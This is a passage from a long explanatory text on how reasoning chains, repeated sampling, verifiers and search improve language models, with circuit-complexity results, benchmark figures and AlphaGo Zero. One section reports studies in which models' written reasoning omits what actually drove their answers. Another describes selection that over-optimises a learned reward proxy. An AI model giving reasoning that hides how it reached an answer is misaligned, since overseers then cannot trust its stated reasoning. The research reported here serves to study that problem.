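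The model describes what writers do, but experiments were needed to show which parts of the process improve the text. Ronald Kellogg (1988) had students write letters, some with an outline and some without, and told them to start with either a rough draft or a polished one. Outlining led to better letters, but starting with a rough draft made no difference to quality. In a second experiment, a mental outline worked as well as a written one, so the benefit seems to come from the planning itself.

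Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, cover the teaching of writing in schools. Graham and Perin (2007) combined studies of pupils aged about nine to eighteen and measured the gain in writing quality in standard deviations. Activities before writing, such as gathering and organising ideas, added 0.32. Teaching pupils explicit strategies for planning, revising and editing added 0.82, and having them work together on their texts added 0.75. Graham, Hebert and Harris (2015) did the same for feedback to younger pupils. Feedback from adults added 0.87, self-assessment 0.62, feedback from other pupils 0.58 and feedback from computers 0.38. These pupils were still learning to write, often over weeks of lessons, so a professional novelist would probably gain less from the same help. As in the casino data, though, the largest gain from feedback came from someone other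 than the writer.

Revision without such help can be useless. Bracewell, Scardamalia and Bereiter (1978) found that fourth-graders, aged about nine, hardly changed anything when they revised. Eighth-graders' changes did more harm than good, and twelfth-graders, who were close to leaving school, made only slightly more changes for the better than for the worse. Revising works only as well as the writer can judge which version is better, so a writer without that judgement can revise a manuscript six times without improving it.

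### What another hour adds

The two tournament studies allow a rough estimate of how the gain changes with time. Vidulich and Tsang's grandmasters had 24 times as long per move in the slow games and lost 47% less. Chabris and Hearst's had about six times as long and made 27% fewer blunders. If every doubling of the time removes the same fraction of the errors, the reductions are 13% and 11% per doubling. The studies measured errors differently, and comparing two speeds can't establish the shape of a curve, so the agreement may be a coincidence. If the pattern holds, each further reduction of the same proportion requires doubling the time again, from three minutes to six, then to twelve, then to twenty-four. Halving the errors would take about thirty to fifty-five times as long.

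The gains from repeated guessing shrink sooner. If the guesses have a correlation of 0.5, averaging in the second removes 25% of the original variance, the third about 8% and the tenth about half a per cent. In writing, another hour seems to help most when it brings in outside information, such as a fact the author looks up or a reader's complaint.

Even where time helps most, it makes up for only a modest difference in ability. Garry Kasparov performed at a rating of 2646 instead of his usual 2750 when he played several masters at once and so had much less time for each game. That drop would have moved him from first in the world to about sixtieth, but he would still have played far better than any club player who had a whole afternoon to think. Burns found that players' rankings in five-minute games accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variation in their rankings at slower chess, so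 more time improves people's play without greatly changing who is better than whom. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied how players of different strengths examine positions, judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood more about a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

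## What does reasoning step by step add to a direct answer?

A chess player can think longer about a harder position, but a language model that answers directly can't, because every forward pass goes through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Each layer uses the results of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can work through before it produces a token. Within a layer, the model can do many operations in parallel, such as comparing every word of a long document with all the words before it, so a longer document adds parallel work but no layers.

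### Forty swaps under five cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 3. Someone swaps the cups in positions 3 and 5, then those in 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 5, and so on for forty swaps. The ball moves from position 3 to 5, stays there during the second swap, and then moves to 2. A model that has to name the final position without writing out intermediate steps has the whole list of swaps in its input, but the effect of each swap on the ball depends on where the previous one left it. If each layer handled one swap, a network with 32 layers would get through only the first 32.

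If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap (5, 5, 2 and so on), each pass only has to read the last position, find the next swap and work out where the ball goes. A few layers are enough for that, and the next pass starts again with the full set. Each extra swap adds one short line. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the calculation to zero. They use it to explain why, in an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered directly, since the dots added passes but recorded nothing for later passes to use.

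The written method depends on every line being correct, because a mistake in one carries over into the next. If the model gets each line right 99% of the time, it has a 67% chance of getting all forty lines right. At 99.9% per line, the chance is 96%.

Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five cups, and so do two rearrangements in a row. Without writing anything down, a network could therefore combine the forty swaps in neighbouring pairs to get twenty rearrangements, then ten, five, three, two and one. That takes six rounds, so 32 layers might be enough after all. But a thousand swaps would take ten rounds, and a million would take twenty. Is there any method that works in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list?

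### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists approach this question by comparing language models with circuits. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from other positions in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about these networks. The circuits used in the comparison consist of simple gates that take in ones and zeros. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

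TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, meaning a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however long the input. The number of gates may grow no faster than some power of the input's length. TC0 includes some substantial tasks, such as multiplying two long numbers or telling whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

Transformers that answer without written steps can solve only problems in TC0, assuming they store each number with about log n bits for an input of length n, which is enough to count up to n. To prove this, theorists simulate each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Each circuit has a fixed depth and the number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit also has a fixed depth.

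David Barrington proved in 1986 that working out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects, such as cups, is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass. Following one ball is no easier, because in Barrington's construction either every cup ends up where it started or every cup has moved, so the final position of one ball is enough to tell which happened.

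### How the power grows with the length of the chain

The effect of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the length n of the input. These are the main results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey:

| Length of chain | What the transformers can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| About log n steps | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax attention, about log n bits per number |
| About n steps | Nothing that takes more than quadratic time | Average-hard attention, about log n bits |
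| Any power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Average-hard attention, about log n bits |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute | Softmax attention, about log n bits |

Softmax attention, which real models use, gives some weight to every token that a position can attend to. Average-hard attention is an idealisation that gives equal weight to the highest-scoring tokens and none to the rest.

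A chain of about log n steps adds so little because a circuit can try all the possible chains at once. If each token had two possible values, an input of 1,000 tokens would allow a chain of about ten tokens, and there are only 1,024 of those. The circuit checks in parallel which chain the model would really have written and takes the answer that goes with it. With V possible tokens and c × log₂ n steps, the number of chains is:

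V^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ V)

This is still a fixed power of n, so the circuit stays within the size limit for TC0. With a chain of n steps, the number of possibilities grows exponentially, and the circuit would exceed that limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a chain of n steps is enough for the cup game, or for any other process that has a fixed number of possible states and takes in one item at a time.

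They also proved the result about polynomial time, a running time that grows no faster than some power of n. Half of the proof is simple, because each pass takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes does too, and the model can't solve problems that need more time than that. For the other half, they designed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, the network adds up the recorded movements, finds the machine's last visit to that position, and reads what the machine wrote there. This design needs average-hard attention and small changes to how transformers normally mask and rescale their inputs.

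All these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show that any particular model will fail on forty swaps. The advantage of a longer chain also depends on the conjecture that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has proved this.

Some experimental models get more serial steps by feeding their internal activity back through the layers instead of writing words, which leaves no intermediate steps for a person to read. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) showed that the number of these loops needs to grow only with the longest sequence of dependent operations, whereas a written chain grows with the total number of operations. With the pairing shortcut, forty swaps would take six loops or 39 written steps.

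### What trained models do with the cups

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that first wrote out intermediate results solved the task well. Writing these results might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers also trained models to predict the same results without being able to read them back. Those models did worse than the ones that could read them.

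Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave existing models a similar test. The models had to give the final arrangement of four letters in four boxes after between 2 and 24 swaps. A random guess would be right 4.2% of the time. The largest of the 25 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, solved 99.7% of the 24-swap problems when it wrote out the boxes after each swap. When it could write only the answer, it solved 58% of the two-swap problems and 3.9% of those with four or more swaps.

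The theorems do not explain this failure. Barrington's proof needs at least five objects, and the pairing shortcut would handle four swaps in two rounds. Suitable weights could therefore track four swaps in one pass, but training hadn't produced them. Training can sometimes produce such weights, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can learn to do internally what it first learned to do in writing. The leading models are also much larger than those Xin tested and may manage more swaps at once.

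### One long chain or many short ones

A model could also spend its extra passes on many short attempts. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a maze-like task. Each problem has two identical, separate networks of points, each with a possible exit, and the start is in one of them. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections and has to say which exit it can reach from the start, so guessing is right half the time.

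The researchers first proved that a single chain of polynomial length can solve every such problem, while a majority vote among a polynomial number of very short chains does hardly better than guessing. TC0 circuits can compute a chain of fixed length, and the vote adds only one more gate. If voting worked, these circuits could therefore tell whether two points in a network are connected, which most theorists believe they can't. The number of short chains would therefore have to grow faster than any power of n, though not necessarily exponentially.

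The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a simplified model of reasoning, in which each step looks up the neighbours of a point that the search has already found. Each network is a series of junctions, with a short and a long route from one junction to the next, and the search has to guess at every junction. If it is limited to fewer than about 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route, its chance of getting through shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions. If it can take slightly more than twice as many steps as the shortest route, a single attempt almost always succeeds when there are many junctions. The researchers assume that transformers reason in this restricted way, and they support that assumption with experiments.

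In those experiments, they trained small transformers with four layers on networks that also had dead ends. A model that had learned only from shortest routes couldn't tell which way to go at a junction, and its success rate matched that of a random choice. For a network with d junctions, the chance of picking the shortest route at random is:

P = 1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

A single attempt has a 1 in 48 chance of finding the route with three junctions and a 1 in 768 chance with five. To have a 90% chance of finding it at least once, you would need about 110 attempts for three junctions and about 1,770 for five. With three junctions, the model's accuracy rose with the number of attempts, as expected from these odds. Another model, trained on complete searches that included the wrong turns, solved the five-junction networks perfectly with one long chain of reasoning.

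Three models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning before they did better than guessing. Voting among several chains of reasoning helped only once the chains reached that length.

One long attempt therefore works better than many short ones when each step depends on the one before. Suppose every clue in a mystery makes sense only in light of the previous one. A hundred friends with a minute each would all get stuck near the beginning, and counting their votes wouldn't help, but one friend with a free afternoon might solve it. Short attempts do better when a single lucky idea is enough. Even on the maze task, lengthening the chain brought diminishing returns, and beyond a certain length adding more attempts was more efficient. Mirtaheri and colleagues expect the best mix of length and number of attempts to depend on the problem.

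### From possible weights to learned ones

Merrill and Sabharwal chose their transformer's weights by hand, but a real model has to learn its weights from examples, most of them shorter than the hardest problems it will meet. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied which chains a transformer can learn from short examples and then continue correctly on longer ones. They proved that, under an idealised account of learning with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking word order, such chains solve only problems in TC0. Under these conditions, the model doesn't learn to gain the advantage of a long chain, although weights that would provide it exist.

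One obstacle is finding the right place in a long text. If the model has written "2" a dozen times, it has to work out which one is current. Kraus and colleagues proposed giving every item its own label and recording both the old and the new value at each change. In the cup game, the model would write "swap 17: the ball moves from 4 to 2" instead of "2". They proved that if the supply of labels grows with the problem, transformers can learn chains that carry out any computation and still work at greater lengths. In their experiments on rearranging five objects, small transformers with labels handled problems 1.7 times as long as those in training. Llama 3.3 70B and two other existing models also did better on long problems when the prompts used numbers as labels. Xin had met the same difficulty in early trials with unlabelled boxes, where the small models got almost every step wrong, so the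 final version numbered the boxes and steps and repeated each swap.

Training can also lengthen a model's chains without anyone supplying longer examples. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned from direct routes, had it attempt new mazes, and trained it further on its own successful attempts. Some of these attempts backtracked, which none of the original examples did. After four rounds, the model wrote valid routes for 92% of three-junction mazes, up from 21%, and its chains had become longer.

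### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model can also arrive at an answer in one pass and then write reasons that played no part in producing it. Xin reviews several studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a misleading feature of a prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that on many tasks larger models' answers depended less on that reasoning than smaller models' answers did.

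Xin's results with the boxes suggest the opposite. Xin replaced one line of each model's working with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. Qwen3-14B carried on from the false line and gave the matching wrong answer 99.6% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 model did so only 18% of the time, largely because it couldn't track the boxes reliably. No model returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of cases.

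The difference probably depends on whether the model needs the steps. Qwen3-14B cannot track four swaps without writing, so its answer has to come from the written steps. On an easier question, the model may already have the answer, and the steps can be wrong or irrelevant without affecting it. Suppose a model writes pages of reasoning before its detective names the street a visitor came from. Those pages are good evidence of how the model found the street only if it couldn't have named the street without them.

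### Reasoning switched on and off

Many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, which allows a direct comparison. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 60 without reasoning on an index that combines ten benchmarks, and *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports a score of 70 with reasoning. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models sorted astronomical observations into five classes. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 percentage points, and among the models that benefited, the stronger ones gained more.

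These gains are far smaller than the one in Xin's test, partly because few questions are as strictly serial as forty swaps, and partly because a model may still reason in its answer when its reasoning mode is off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B did this on maths problems. Comparing a model's results with the mode on and off therefore tends to understate what reasoning adds to a direct answer.

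Reasoning adds little to tasks that a model can already do without it, and it can make answers worse. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the letters of a text, Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with and without reasoning on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B got worse at recognising palindromes when it reasoned. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tests whether models can track a ball hidden under one of several cups in a video. When nobody moved the cups, Gemini 3 Pro often located the ball correctly, then described a long series of swaps that had never happened and gave the wrong cup.

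Imitating a particular person also seems to involve few steps that depend on one another. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people had answered survey questions. Reasoning changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points but made each prediction take 3 to 21 times as long.

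## What does sampling many answers and keeping one add?

Suppose a language model has a 2% chance of solving a detective's puzzle in one attempt. A hundred attempts will probably include a correct solution. Someone or something then has to pick it out, and generating more attempts doesn't make it easier to recognise.

### The chance that at least one answer is right

If each attempt is right with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is therefore:

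coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, coverage is 18% for 10 attempts, 87% for 100 and 98% for 200.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This holds for a model that starts each attempt from the same prompt and never sees its other answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compared five separate runs of one model on the same problems and found that each problem's success rate changed almost no more than chance would explain. But independent attempts can still repeat the same mistake, as a loaded die can keep landing on the same face.

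Coverage across a set of problems grows more slowly than the formula suggests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered correctly 27% of the time on average on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. If every problem had a 27% success rate, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The success rates measured for the individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

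For example, if a model solves one problem 52% of the time and another 2% of the time, the average is again 27%. Ten attempts at each problem will almost always solve the easier one but have only an 18% chance of solving the harder one, so the average coverage is 59%. About half of the extra attempts go to a problem the model has already solved.

When a model attempts many problems of varying difficulty, the hardest ones eventually determine how fast the unsolved share falls. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that if enough problems have success rates close to zero, this share falls roughly as n^(−b), where n is the number of attempts per problem and b is a constant. This holds even though the chance of failing every attempt at any single solvable problem shrinks exponentially with n. If b is 0.5, halving the unsolved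 share takes four times as many attempts, and cutting it to a quarter takes sixteen times as many. The share can't fall below the fraction of problems that the model can never solve.

### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt. With 250 attempts per fault, it found a working fix for 56%, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. The same tests picked out and graded the fixes, so getting this result in practice requires good tests before the fault is fixed.

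Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt with a better model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Some much weaker models improved even more. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 57% when given 10,000 attempts. The grading covered only the final answer, so the 57% may include many lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in a different case. They read the working behind 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school mathematics problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. However, no Pythia model solved any of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

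### Recognising the right answer

A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones can still accept mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare. If the model that is right 2% of the time produces 10,000 answers, 200 are right and 9,800 are wrong. The verifier accepts 190 of the right answers and 490 of the wrong ones, so only 28% of the 680 answers it accepts are right.

Iyengar derives the general formula for a system that picks at random from the accepted answers and fails if there are none:

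P(success) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

Here a is the chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019), and s is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong (0.019 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068). As n grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Attempts | Chance that a right answer is among them | Chance that the system returns a right answer |
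|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 28% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 28% |

The first hundred attempts make the system about fifteen times as likely to succeed, and the next nine hundred add nothing. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the limit on the system's success rate would rise only to 29%, but if it accepted 0.2% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the limit would rise to 91%. Even with the original verifier, 95% of accepted answers would be right if the model were right half the time. The verifier's mistakes therefore matter most on hard questions, where extra attempts are most needed.

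Even running a program on tests doesn't remove the problem, because passing the tests isn't quite the same as working. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the same fix could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. In the set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

Mathematics problems written in ordinary language have no such tests, so the researchers tried a learned verifier and majority voting instead. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from choosing a correct answer for 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

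### When the vote elects a wrong answer

Majority voting keeps the answer that appears most often, even if it has less than half the votes. It needs no trained verifier, and it works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of a model's answers are right and no single wrong answer makes up more than 5%, a vote over a few dozen samples will almost always pick the right one.

Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose 30% of the answers are right, 40% share one mistake and the rest are scattered. A single answer is right 30% of the time, but the right answer wins only about 11% of the time with 100 votes and less than once in 10,000 with 1,000, because extra votes make the most common answer more likely to win. Coverage, the chance that at least one sampled answer is right, is practically 100% well before 100 samples.

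Bay and Yearick call the resulting limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value in a set. Accuracy can't settle above the share of problems whose most common answer is right, however many votes there are. They measured it with 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. About 27% of single answers were right. Voting reached 45% after about 64 answers and then hardly changed, while coverage climbed to 88%. On easier school problems, 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 100% coverage, compared with an accuracy of 87% for voting and 77% for single answers.

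Voting got 45% of the problems right, although the 1B model was right more than half the time on only 20% of them. On most of the problems that voting solved, the right answer won without a majority because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

The paper also describes a correlation ceiling, which limits how precisely a set of answers can measure a model's average score. As with one person's repeated guesses, answers to the same problem with correlation ρ never give more precision than 1/ρ independent answers, however many there are. Bay and Yearick estimated correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on two sets of problems, so 10,000 answers to one problem would measure the average score only about as precisely as two independent answers. The answers are correlated because problems differ in difficulty, and two answers to an easy problem will probably both be right.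 The ceiling doesn't limit coverage or voting, but it means that a tester who wants a more precise score should add problems rather than attempts.

### Judges and authors with the same blind spots

Real verifiers don't make their mistakes independently, so adding a second one to a weak one helps less than it otherwise would. If two verifiers each accepted 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and their mistakes were independent, 88% of the answers that both accepted would be right, up from 28% with one verifier. But Iyengar examined eight language models that had judged answers to MATH problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the models. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the system's success by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

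On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine judgements improved success by 1.2 points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. More judgements help only if they help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A majority vote can reinforce a mistake that most judges share.

Using a different model to write some of the answers helps less than one might hope, because different models often find the same problems hard. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their answers added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent.

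Better models may also produce mistakes that are harder to catch. In data from 17 models that wrote short programs, 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A stronger model's wrong programs probably fail only in unusual cases that the basic tests don't cover.

An author who writes twenty drafts and keeps one acts as both the model and the verifier. The false belief that causes an error in a draft also makes the author approve of it. Conan Doyle may have rarely accepted bad deductions, but he would have accepted the one about the bicycle tracks almost every time. An editor who rode a bicycle could have caught the error, but one who shared his belief would only have made him more confident.

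Authors remember their earlier drafts and can decide to try something else, whereas a model that samples independently may write the same wrong answer in forty of a hundred attempts. But authors can also get stuck on an early idea, which independent sampling avoids.

### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-n sampling changes which answers a system gives without changing the model. The size of this change has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the model might write by the verifier's score, and let u be the share of its direct answers that score lower than a given one. For a direct answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so u has the probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is the average logarithm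 of that density:

KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 once n is large.

The formula is exact if scores never tie and every possible answer is very unlikely. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a tighter bound for models with only a few likely answers. For example, if a model can say only "yes" or "no", each with a probability of 50%, always choosing "yes" moves the distribution by ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 for a hundred attempts.

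A verifier can only choose an answer that appears among the attempts, so best-of-n can't make any particular answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. If the model would write a brilliant deduction once in a million answers, a hundred attempts have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it, however good the verifier is. Sampling can regularly give a character ideas that the model rarely writes, but not ideas it would never write.

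### Selecting too hard

A learned verifier's score only approximates an answer's quality, so picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples can eventually yield worse answers. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a learned verifier with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained smaller verifiers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large one would prefer. They then used a small verifier to choose the best of n answers to a user's instruction, and scored the choice with the large one. As n grew, the small verifier's score kept rising,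 while the large verifier's score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large verifier's score followed:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the small verifier. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 100 answers, the whole gain would be lost at about five million. Larger verifiers and more training comparisons gave better results.

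Random errors in the score alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Only half of the chosen answer's apparent advantage is then real, but selecting from more answers still improves quality. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the answers with the highest scores.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen on questions with definite answers. Suppose a verifier gives right answers an average score of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and wrong answers an average of 45 with a standard deviation of 15. The right answers are clearly better on average, but the scores of the wrong ones vary more. The highest of n normally distributed scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations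 above the average. With 10 answers of each kind, the best right answer scores about 81 and the best wrong one about 77. With 1,000 of each, they score about 97 and 101, and the system picks a wrong answer. The two are level at:

n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

In this example, n* is e^4.5, or about 90. The formula is approximate and doesn't account for how many of the answers are right.

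To test this on real scores, Yano and colleagues applied six learned verifiers to the answers from *Large Language Monkeys*, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a model. In 71% of the cases, right answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a larger variance in their scores. With one of the verifiers, accuracy on the problems that showed over-optimisation fell from 15.7% with 32 answers to 4.9% with 8,192, but accuracy across all problems rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. A rule that estimated n* from the scores and stopped sampling there used 28% fewer answers, with an overall accuracy of 39.4%.

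A verifier trained on more human judgements can reliably choose among more answers, but the improvement is slow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested learned verifiers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters against a judge with 70 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever was smaller. On this formula, doubling the gain from a verifier trained on a thousand comparisons would require about a trillion.

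### How many answers to draw

The best number of attempts depends on how the system chooses among them. With an exact verifier, more attempts can only help. With majority voting, a few dozen are usually enough. With a learned verifier, the best number depends on the verifier's errors, which have to be measured.

The benefit also varies by model. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, drew 64 answers per problem from small models trained in various ways. They used four statistics, including how widely a model's answers varied and how early a correct one appeared, to rank the models by how much best-of-n would help them. The predicted and measured gains had a rank correlation of 0.90. An earlier version with eighteen statistics could not predict the gains from majority voting at all.

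Iyengar proposes a method, SPLIT, for dividing a fixed budget between drawing answers, using different models and checking the results. It estimates success rates and the verifier's errors from a small sample of problems with known answers, and calculates which division should work best. Across the settings tested, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The sample has to resemble the problems the system will later be given.

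Always using the strongest model, for example, lost about 12 points on MATH in a test with a simulated verifier. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama used as much of the budget as about eight from the small model. The tightest budgets were therefore too small for even one answer from the large model, while SPLIT drew three from the small one and solved 36% of the problems. Always applying a verifier also hurt when a software agent had only one attempt at each fault. Discarding the fixes that a learned verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected working fixes and the agent had no other attempts to replace them.

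## What does search guided by a verifier add?

Best-of-n sampling uses a verifier only on finished answers. If a language model makes a mistake on the second line of a proof, it still writes the other fifty lines before the verifier rejects the result. Search applies the verifier to partial solutions, so a system can abandon that proof after two lines and work on a more promising one.

Checking partial solutions can save a lot of work. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each takes about five billion attempts to open, on average, if you get no feedback until all ten digits are right. If each dial clicks at the right digit, you can set the dials one at a time, which takes at most a hundred settings. But the click has to be reliable. If you settle on the right digit for each dial only 90% of the time and never go back, you have about a 35% chance of opening the lock. Good search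 methods therefore keep several partial solutions and can return to ones they passed over.

### One cycle of tree search

Tree search records the partial solutions it has tried as a tree. In a board game, the current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch that leads to a new position. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, combined tree search with a neural network. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and estimated the player's chance of winning.

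Suppose that a position has three possible moves and the search has already run ten cycles:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits so far | Average estimate of winning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| B | 30% | 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Without search, the program would play A, the move with the highest probability. The search instead ranks the moves by a score:

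score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate of winning after the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all three. The constant c, which is 1 here, sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

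The next cycle first selects B, which has the highest score. The search picks the opponent's most promising reply by the same rule, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It expands the tree by adding that position and the network's probabilities for the moves from there. The network evaluates the position and puts the chance of winning at, say, 0.80. Finally, the search updates every move on the path. B now has four visits and an average of (3 × 0.60 + 0.80)/4 = 0.65.

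On the next cycle B scores 0.85 and A scores 0.73, so the search explores B again. If the new position had received a low estimate of 0.10, B's score would have dropped to 0.67 and the search would have gone back to A. After many cycles, the program plays the move with the most visits.

### The same network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero allows an unusually clean measurement, because its makers could switch off the search and leave the network unchanged. Silver and colleagues (2017) did this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search and five seconds a move, the rating was 5,185. In chess, the gap between a bright beginner and a contender for the world championship is smaller than that. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would expect to score:

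1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 0.000005

That is about one win in 200,000 games, although the figure is an extrapolation from a tournament among several programs. On the same scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 was rated 3,739. Search raised a single network from just below the Fan Hui version to far above the Lee Sedol version.

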